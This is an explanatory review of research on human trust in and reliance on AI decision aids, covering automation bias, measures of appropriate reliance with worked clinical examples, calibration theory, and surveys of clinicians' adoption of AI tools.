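# Trust in AI-Assisted Human Decision-Making: Adoption, Reliance and the Final Decision

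## What trust, reliance and final authority mean

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. For example, doctors receive suggested diagnoses, judges receive estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and caseworkers and managers receive scores for the people whose files they handle. Research on this arrangement began before today's AI, with studies of autopilots and control-room alarms. Much of it is about whether people trust the machines they work with more or less than they should, and how this affects their decisions.

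Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 50 US doctors one such decision in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. The doctors watched a video in which an actor played a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and a little short of breath after a morning walk, had recovered within minutes, and mentioned a father's heart attack. They also saw a heart tracing with subtle changes. At first, 62% chose a daily baby aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days. Only 12% chose the answer that the guidelines supported, a full dose of aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Each doctor then read a recommendation from GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI trained on text that answers in ordinary language. The doctors could then change their answers or keep them. In a clinic, the doctor would then sign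 an order, and the patient would go to the emergency department or go home.

Trust may matter at three points in this sequence. The first is adoption, which is whether a hospital or doctor starts using the tool and keeps using it. The second is reliance, which is whether the doctor lets the tool's advice shape the order. The third is whether the resulting order is better than the one the doctor would have signed alone. Researchers call this improvement augmentation, or synergy if the order is also better than what the AI would have chosen by itself. A doctor may trust a tool without using it, or use it without making better decisions.

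Goh and colleagues mainly observed reliance. They showed the advice to every participant, so their study provides no information about adoption. Because the patient was an actor, they could judge decisions only by how closely the doctors followed the guidelines. Average scores on four questions rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

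### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual definition of trust in a machine comes from engineering. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another human, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because a doctor who could check every recommendation without effort, or who had nothing to lose from a bad one, would not need to trust the machine.

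Earlier authors had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk and the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated these ideas using a sequence from social psychology. Information and experience produce beliefs about the machine, the beliefs produce an attitude (trust), the attitude produces an intention to rely, and the intention becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but lacks the time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they distrust. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but still bases sentences on the score because there is no alternative or to shift some of the responsibility.

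Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they do. In the survey *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 doctors said that they trusted AI recommendations. That figure does not show what they would do with a particular recommendation. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between trust and reliance.

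Eckhardt and colleagues report that some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for inanimate objects, which they think people can only rely on. This objection has little bearing on the evidence, provided that "trust" means the attitude Lee and See described and does not imply that the machine has made a promise.

Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs the task at hand, whatever its users think of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches that performance, both overall and from case to case. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the machine can do. A doctor who trusts a tool's advice equally for routine and unusual patients, when the tool is much worse on the unusual ones, has poor resolution even if the average level of trust is right.

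### From cockpits to case files

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance on it, from disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a job without regard to what is left for the human. Lee and See gave examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

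Parasuraman and Riley argued that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches nearly every fault but also sounds in 5% of fault-free checks. Operators will then hear roughly 50 false alarms for every real one. They can easily learn to ignore the alarm, which is a mistake when the fault is real.

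These ideas had to be adjusted to fit AI. An autopilot carries out a task, whereas COMPAS makes a prediction and a judge decides what to do. Researchers therefore added a model from the psychology of advice, the judge-advisor system, in which one party advises and the other decides. They also began to measure reliance on each recommendation separately. Over-reliance now usually means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

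Two tendencies make these errors more likely. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects it with under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, when people act on a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

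*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both how much people relied on an aid and how reliable they thought it was. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that was 94% reliable, and Skitka told them that the aid could err but their other instruments never did. On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events on which it stayed silent, while those without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, they followed an average of 3.92. Yet they guessed that the aid was only about 82% reliable. They underestimated it and still followed it too readily, which is hard to describe on a single scale from distrust to trust.

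*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older research, found that both experts and novices were complacent about automation and that simple practice did not remove the complacency.

### Why more trust is not always better

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) noted in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that most research on automation bias still came from aviation and process control. They studied it in medicine, with an experiment in which 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The students knew that alerts could be wrong and could check them against a drug reference.

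The table shows their results alongside the chest-pain case. That case can illustrate all four rows because GPT-4's successors did not always repeat its advice. When Goh and colleagues entered the case into ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test.

| The AI's advice | The doctor's response | Name | The chest-pain patient | Students' responses in Lyell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
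| Right | Follows | Appropriate reliance | AI advises the emergency department; patient goes | 91.7% of correct alerts |
| Right | Rejects | Under-reliance | AI advises the emergency department; patient waits for a test | 8.3% of correct alerts |
| Wrong | Follows | Over-reliance | AI advises the test; patient waits | 64.3% of false alerts |
| Wrong | Rejects | Appropriate reliance | AI advises the test; patient goes to the emergency department | 35.7% of false alerts |

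Suppose a doctor faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right in 80 of them, and the doctor follows it 70% of the time without being able to tell good advice from bad. The doctor will reject 24 right recommendations (under-reliance) and follow 14 wrong ones (over-reliance), making 38 mistakes. If greater trust leads the doctor to follow the AI 90% of the time, under-reliance falls to 8 cases and over-reliance rises to 18. Total mistakes fall to 26, though four patients are worse off. With an AI that is right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same increase in trust raises the total from 54 mistakes to 58. A general increase in trust reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. To reduce both, the doctor has to tell good advice from bad.

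In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system's recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. A clinician who trusted the system as much as its overall performance justified would therefore have trusted it too much in those cases.

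Applying these labels requires someone to know the right answer. The labels work for a drug that a patient must not take, but they fit less well when an LLM's answer is partly right or the question has no settled answer. Ibrahim and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of studying reliance on LLMs.

### Final authority and the override

Final authority means that the AI recommends and a human makes the decision and answers for it. Under supervision, by contrast, the AI makes the decision and a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, whether the recommendation was good or bad.

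People who make the final decision with AI advice can do better or worse than the AI alone. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical-care doctors six complex sepsis decisions with imperfect AI advice. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a diagnosis trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

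A signature is also little evidence of how someone reached a decision. If the doctor had already chosen the emergency department before the AI recommended it, the doctor agreed with the AI but may not have relied on it. Many experiments therefore record people's decisions both before and after they see the advice.

### How researchers test these questions

In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, so the groups differ only by chance and in their use of the AI. The chest-pain study instead randomised which actor a doctor saw. Every doctor received AI advice, so the rise in scores is a before-and-after comparison, and some doctors might have improved on a second look without any AI. The diagnosis trial did randomise access to GPT-4. Doctors without it scored a median of 74%, and the adjusted difference between the groups was 2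 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. This interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Both were vignette studies, in which participants judged a written or filmed case as if it were real. Everyone faces the same case and the researchers can set the right answer in advance, but participants' decisions can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. Small design choices can also affect the results. For example, GPT-4 received a text summary that described the abnormality on the heart tracing, which the doctors had to spot for themselves.

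When researchers cannot decide who gets the AI, they may look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that divides otherwise similar people into those with the AI and those without it. For instance, one office may get a new tool a year before its neighbour. Comparing the two offices is valid only if nothing else relevant changed in just one of them.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled result reflects whatever the studies have in common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, so an average over such studies would reveal little about surgeons or judges.

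To pool results measured on different scales, researchers convert them to a common unit, often Hedges' g. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Students in Skitka's study averaged 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10, so g is about 0.5. The typical student with the aid did better than roughly 69% of those without it. But students also followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, which can't be seen from the average.

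Surveys can show what people say about trust and adoption. Experiments with laypeople or professionals can show when people follow right and wrong advice, and field trials can show whether decisions and outcomes change in real work. Administrative records can show how often officials override a system, but seldom why. Law and case reports can show who was held accountable for a decision, and theory can show what would have to be true for trust to improve decisions.

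## Theory: what trust must do for the final decision to improve

A recommendation can improve a decision only by changing it, so it matters only when the person and the AI disagree. In those cases, whether it helps depends on which of them was right.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) builds two measures on this idea. The person decides alone, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who scored 100% on both would end up right whenever their first answer or the AI's was right.

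Schemmer and colleagues left out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement alone is not evidence of reliance. Simpler measures, such as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, include those cases. These measures therefore count a doctor who gave up a correct cancer diagnosis on the AI's advice the same way as a doctor who would have missed the cancer anyway.

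In their experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews. Participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations switched to a correct answer 29.6% of the time and kept their own correct answer 71.9% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. Both associations were small, and the researchers asked about trust only after the task, so the results can't show that trust caused the behaviour. But we would expect this pattern if trust makes people more willing to follow all advice, good and bad.

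### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| Who is right at first | Cases | When the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | Always |
| Only the AI | 22 | If the doctor switches |
| Only the doctor | 12 | If the doctor holds firm |
| Neither | 8 | Never |

The AI alone scores 80 and the doctor alone scores 70. Let *a* be the doctor's relative AI reliance and *b* the doctor's relative self-reliance. If the doctor never changes an answer that matches the AI's, the final score is 58 + 22*a* + 12*b*. The score can't exceed 92, because both are wrong in eight cases.

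| Doctor | *a* | *b* | Share of disagreements in which the doctor follows the AI | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.4 | 66% | 78.2 |
| More trust | 0.9 | 0.2 | 86% | 80.2 |
| Better judgement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 76% | 83.8 |

At the starting point, the doctor follows the AI in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, so the doctor can barely tell good advice from bad. More trust raises these figures to 90% and 80%. The doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad, but the score still rises by two points because the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the doctor is.

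More trust can raise the doctor's score only so far. A doctor who always followed the AI would score exactly 80. If the doctor still followed the AI only ten percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, the best possible score would be 81.2. A doctor who settled every disagreement with a weighted coin would score between 70 and 80, depending on the weighting. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that "blindly" following an AI more often can raise expected accuracy even if people are no better at recognising its mistakes.

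The doctor with better judgement still follows 90% of the right advice but now follows only half of the wrong advice. This doctor scores 83.8 while following the AI less often than the doctor with more trust.

Schemmer and colleagues point out that to beat the AI alone, a person must save more decisions by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice. At the starting point, the doctor saves 4.8 decisions and loses 6.6, and so does worse than the AI alone. With *a* at 0.7, *b* would have to be above 0.55 for the doctor to do better. Beating the AI gets harder as it improves, because there are fewer cases in which only the person is right.

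How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. The final score, in turn, is a poor measure of how people use the AI, because different behaviour can produce the same score. In the worked example, a doctor with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4 scores 84.8, and so does a doctor with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.95. The first follows the AI in 86% of disagreements and the second in 47%, so training designed for one would not help the other.

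### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Over-reliance is usually defined in hindsight, as following AI advice that turned out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor follows an AI that is right in 95% of similar cases, and this case is one of the other 5%. By this definition the doctor over-relied, although following the advice was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argued that the definition confuses following the AI at the wrong overall rate with following it in the wrong cases.

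To separate them, Guo and colleagues imagined an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. They then compared four scores:

- The baseline is the score of the AI alone or the human alone, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI in disagreements as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
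- The actual score is what the person achieved with the AI.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell cases apart. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

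In the worked example, suppose the files contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to settle all 34 disagreements correctly. The benchmark is then 92, and the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 22 of the 34. At the starting point the doctor follows it in 22.6, almost the same number, so an auditor who checked only how often the doctor overrode the AI would find nothing wrong. The constrained benchmark is 91.4 and the doctor's actual score is 78.2. Of the 13.8 points lost, 0.6 are reliance loss and 13.2 are discrimination loss.

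The doctor shouldn't necessarily keep following the AI at the same rate. For the doctor with more trust, reliance loss rises to 7.4 points, but discrimination loss falls to 4.4 and the score improves. Someone who is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes should follow a more accurate AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, because many of their overrides will be wrong. Guo and colleagues accept that reducing one loss will probably affect the other. Separating the two losses is therefore more useful for diagnosing a problem than for choosing a target rate of reliance.

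Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had online workers answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their trust in general would hardly have helped. In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people look for fake hotel reviews with an AI that was far better at it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by adding people's answers to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown synergy, whatever the participants' level of trust.

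Because few real cases are exactly alike, applying the framework requires researchers to estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. An estimate fitted too closely to the recorded outcomes overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would perform. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases. The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's, so it does not suit a doctor who chooses a dose between the two. It does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

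### What the human needs to know

A person can do better than the AI alone only if they have some way to tell when to overrule it. They may know something about the case that the AI doesn't, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside or a judge notices in the courtroom, or they may have a signal of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much private knowledge can add. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient, and they drew on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which might justify treatment when a single flag could not.

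This result depends on the AI and the doctor having separate evidence. Suppose they read the same X-ray in the same way and flag exactly the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the AI's agreement as a second opinion would believe it was 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They show that, for common ways of scoring errors, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information it adds minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, people do worse with the AI than without it, even though its advice contains useful information.

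In their model, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. When the overlap is small, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from advice. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is large, advice is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes the best decisions at every level of overlap. The model is simplified, since it assumes that people know how accurate each source is and that their only mistake is ignoring the overlap. But it suggests that an AI trained on the files a caseworker already reads may add less than its accuracy implies.

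People can also fail to use useful information. In a task where people judged videos of faces, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People's decisions with the AI contained only 30%.

An AI's own confidence is the obvious signal of when it may be wrong. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that the AI is right in 90% of the cases in which it reports 90% confidence. If the confidence is calibrated, it seems a person could follow the AI when it is confident and decide alone when it isn't.

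Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that combining an AI's confidence with a person's can't guarantee a better decision, even if both are calibrated. Their result covers any fixed rule that turns the two levels of confidence into a yes or no, such as averaging them or deferring to whoever is more confident. Unless the rule practically always defers to the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than the less accurate of the two. For example, an AI might report a 90% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 90 are ill, while a less confident doctor disagrees about ten of them. Deferring to the AI is wrong for all ten if they are the healthy patients, and right for all ten if they are ill. The 90% figure is accurate in both cases, so the doctor can't tell from it whether to defer.

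The theorem has one exception, for a party that is completely certain and calibrated. This suggests letting one party decide and having the other correct only obvious mistakes. Otherwise, people need either sources that err independently or a record of who tends to be right when they disagree. Peng and colleagues think that this helps to explain why most experiments find no synergy. More hopefully, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that people can adopt strategies that guarantee better results on average if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the doctor and the AI are both wrong in eight cases, more than the six expected if their errors were independent.

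A related problem affects even people who use an AI's confidence rationally. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor who would treat a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident of a benefit would also treat when both are 80% confident. They prove that, with some perfectly calibrated AIs, nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions. The AI's confidence is right on average, but it may be wrong among patients about whom the doctor knows something more. They propose adjusting the AI's confidence so that the true chance of a benefit never falls when both the AI's and the doctor's confidence rise. They call this alignment with the human's confidence.

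Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers biased which cards some players saw so that alignment differed. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Adjusting the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group helped by only about two points. The researchers knew the true odds in every pile, whereas hospitals don't know the true odds for their patients. Even so, how much the calibrated AI helped players depended on what they believed beforehand. *Learning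 to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make the best decision rule quicker to learn.

### The case for calibrated trust

When people decide whether to follow a recommendation, they can know at best how likely it is to be right. A person whose trust matches that likelihood has done all that anyone could reasonably ask, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. This is the main argument for designing for calibrated trust rather than the highest possible trust.

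The goal is also easy to express as professional duties. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, matches calibration to the duty to understand a tool's limits. It matches functional specificity, Lee and See's term for trust in particular functions instead of the whole system, to the duty to check output in proportion to the task. A lawyer might reasonably trust a tool to find relevant judgments but check every quotation from them.

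As with the sepsis system, however, calibration to average performance is not enough. In the worked example, a doctor who knew only that the AI scores 80 and doctors score 70 should follow the AI every time. That doctor's trust would be perfectly calibrated to average performance, but the final decisions would score 80, the same as the AI alone. To score higher, the doctor would have to judge correctly when to trust the AI in individual cases.

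Even well-calibrated trust may not be enough to improve the final decision. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Workers who saw the AI's confidence trusted it more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions did not improve. Distrusting a doubtful recommendation helps only if the person has a better answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that people may need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the AI's errors.

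### The objection that trust is the wrong target

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a broader objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, using the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures this was appropriate reliance, because the recommendation was accurate and the hiker followed it. Those measures leave out whether the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

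Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some of them are unknown and the person's goals may be unsettled. They argue that calibrated trust makes sense only in small worlds, because it requires stable goals, a fixed set of options and a right answer to compare with the AI's. An AI may even change what its user wants, and therefore how its advice should be judged. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' framework, which works only once someone has settled what the decision is and what counts as a good result. They would like AI to help people work out their goals and options as well as make the choice.

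The objection holds for an important group of decisions. The chest-pain case had a correct answer because guidelines supplied one, but a real patient might be frail, dread hospitals and prefer a small extra risk to a night in the emergency department. Measuring whether the doctor followed correct advice would not account for the patient's frailty or wishes.

The hiking example, however, counts more against studies that check only whether people agree with correct output than against the idea of calibrated trust. Lee and See defined trust in relation to the user's own goals. The hiker's goal was to get home safely, and a tool that only measures distance deserves little trust for that purpose in a storm. A hiker with well-calibrated trust would have known this.

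Organisations also use many of the systems they buy to answer one narrow question thousands of times, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant will miss a court date. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful for well-defined problems like these. Their alternative, judging the process by which someone decides, is harder to test. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

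For narrow, repeated decisions, calibrated trust remains a sensible aim, provided that it tracks individual cases. But it is only a means to better decisions, and questionnaires are a poor way to check whether trust is improving them. Raees and Papangelis concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. An organisation would learn more by recording people's first answers, the AI's answers, the final decisions and what happened afterwards. It could then calculate both *a* and *b*, but only for decisions with an agreed right answer.

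## Surveys and interviews: does trust lead professionals to adopt AI?

AI advice can change a decision only if the workplace has the tool and the professional opens it. In most research on adoption, professionals report what they think of AI and whether they intend to use it. In these surveys, those who trust AI more are usually also more likely to say they intend to use it, and many researchers conclude that organisations must build trust before people will adopt AI. But few studies measure whether the respondents went on to use it.

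### How the acceptance models work

Most of the surveys use the Technology Acceptance Model, a general model of why people accept new technology that Fred Davis published in 1989. In the model, two beliefs shape a person's attitude to a system: perceived usefulness, or how much they think it would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use, or how free of effort they think using it would be. That attitude shapes their intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use. Under this model, a doctor who expects an AI tool to catch missed fractures and to open inside the usual X-ray viewer should intend to use it and then do so.

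In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others to make the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four main predictors:

- Performance expectancy is the belief that the tool will improve one's work, much like Davis's usefulness.
- Effort expectancy is the belief that the tool will be easy to use.
- Social influence is the belief that colleagues, managers or other important people expect one to use it.
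- Facilitating conditions are practical support, such as training and compatible computers.

The two expectancies and social influence affect the intention to use a tool. Facilitating conditions affect use directly, because a pharmacist who wants to use a tool still can't if the hospital's computers can't run it. The strength of these links may depend on age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

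Neither model includes trust, and researchers have added it at different points. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond willingness*, made it another cause of intention, alongside usefulness and ease of use. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* proposes that students who trust an AI tutor will think it more useful and so intend to use it. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, proposed that judgements about a system produce trust, which then produces the intention to rely on it. *How physicians embrace AI* treats trust as a result of doctors' attitudes, their sense of what the profession expects and their confidence that they can use AI.

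These theories differ on what causes what, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. If people who trust a tool also find it useful, trust may have made the tool seem useful, or they may have come to trust it because it was useful.

### What a path coefficient means

Xie and colleagues surveyed 338 hospital pharmacists in China about AI systems that help with tasks such as choosing doses and spotting dangerous drug combinations. The pharmacists rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which estimates all the links in a model together and gives each one a path coefficient, here measured in standard deviations.

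The path from trust to intention was 0.252. If two pharmacists give the same answers about usefulness, ease of use, social influence and risk, but one scores a standard deviation higher on trust, the model predicts that the more trusting pharmacist's intention to use the system will be 0.252 standard deviations higher. That is about the 60th percentile if the other pharmacist's intention is average. The path from intention to use was 0.676, so the extra trust predicts 0.252 × 0.676 = 0.17 standard deviations more use, or about the 57th percentile if the other pharmacist's use is average.

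Performance expectancy (0.308) and effort expectancy (0.274) had slightly larger path coefficients for intention than trust did. Without adjusting for other beliefs, the correlation between trust and intention was much higher, at 0.694. Pharmacists who trusted the system also tended to find it useful and easy to use, and the model splits the shared association with intention among these overlapping beliefs.

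The size of a path coefficient depends partly on what else the researchers measured. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, the coefficient from trust to intention was 0.019, while the coefficient for awareness and knowledge of AI was 0.505. *AI in Fracture Detection* did not include trust in its model, where the coefficient for performance expectancy was 0.588. These surveys covered different people and tools, which may explain some of the variation, but trust is also hard to separate from a generally good opinion of AI.

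The researchers chose the direction of each path from theory, and the data would not necessarily show whether they chose wrongly. Xie and colleagues also measured use with the same questionnaire and did not check the hospitals' computer records. Only 16 of the 338 pharmacists had never used such a system, so the study is mostly about how much people used a tool they already had and offers little evidence about why anyone started.

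### What reviews of health workers found

Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 17 studies and found that trust was the strongest predictor of intention to use these tools, with a correlation of 0.73. Performance expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions each had a correlation of 0.66.

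This may be partly because the questions overlap. Researchers have measured trust with statements such as "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service". Anyone who agrees with that statement will probably also agree that the AI would be useful. Dingel and colleagues noted that there was little research on whether intention leads to actual use, perhaps because few of these systems had reached clinics.

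Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire leaves out. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them purely qualitative, with samples ranging from small focus groups to more than 1,000 people. Health workers' trust depended on whether they could see how a system reached its advice, had training, and could adapt or overrule the system, and on whether it was reliable, well validated and suited to their work. They also cared about ethics, legal responsibility and a focus on patients. The review left out 13 articles that did not focus on trust, which makes sense for studying what shapes trust but means it can't show whether trust matters more for adoption than slow computers or a lack of staff.

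In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) identified 132 factors, including trust, that affected acceptance and use. They reviewed 67 papers on decision support in hospitals, some of which collected data many years after a system was introduced. Features of the system, such as its usefulness and the quality of its recommendations, made up 44% of all mentions of these factors. Workplace factors, including workflow, training and time pressure, made up 29%, and factors concerning the individual clinician, including trust, made up only 12%.

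Studies mentioned individual factors more often after the first six months of use. This may mean that trust matters more for keeping a tool than for trying it, but the category also includes skill, habit and experience. How often studies mention a factor also doesn't show how important it is. In addition, 13 of the studies were about AI, while 45 were about systems that followed fixed rules or guidelines.

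Two reviews of general practice reached different conclusions. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, most of them qualitative or mixed-methods, and concluded that adoption depends on trust, workflow and preserving the doctor-patient relationship. It did not assess the quality of the studies.

Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko (2026), in *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice*, reviewed 65 studies covering 24,994 general practitioners. The doctors had positive views of the tools' usefulness in 56 studies and of their ease of use in none, yet 63 studies reported that they used the tools. The review concluded that they did so "because they must". Only seven of the studies were about AI or decision support. The others covered tools such as electronic records, which a practice can hardly avoid. Even so, the review shows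 how an employer or health system can get professionals to use a tool whether or not they like it.

Trust in AI also varies with the patient. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at an Atlanta hospital group, mostly in intensive care and emergency medicine, and interviewed 11.

| Type of patient | Clinicians who said they would trust AI |
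|---|---|
| Stable, on an ordinary ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on an ordinary ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, with no clear diagnosis yet | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

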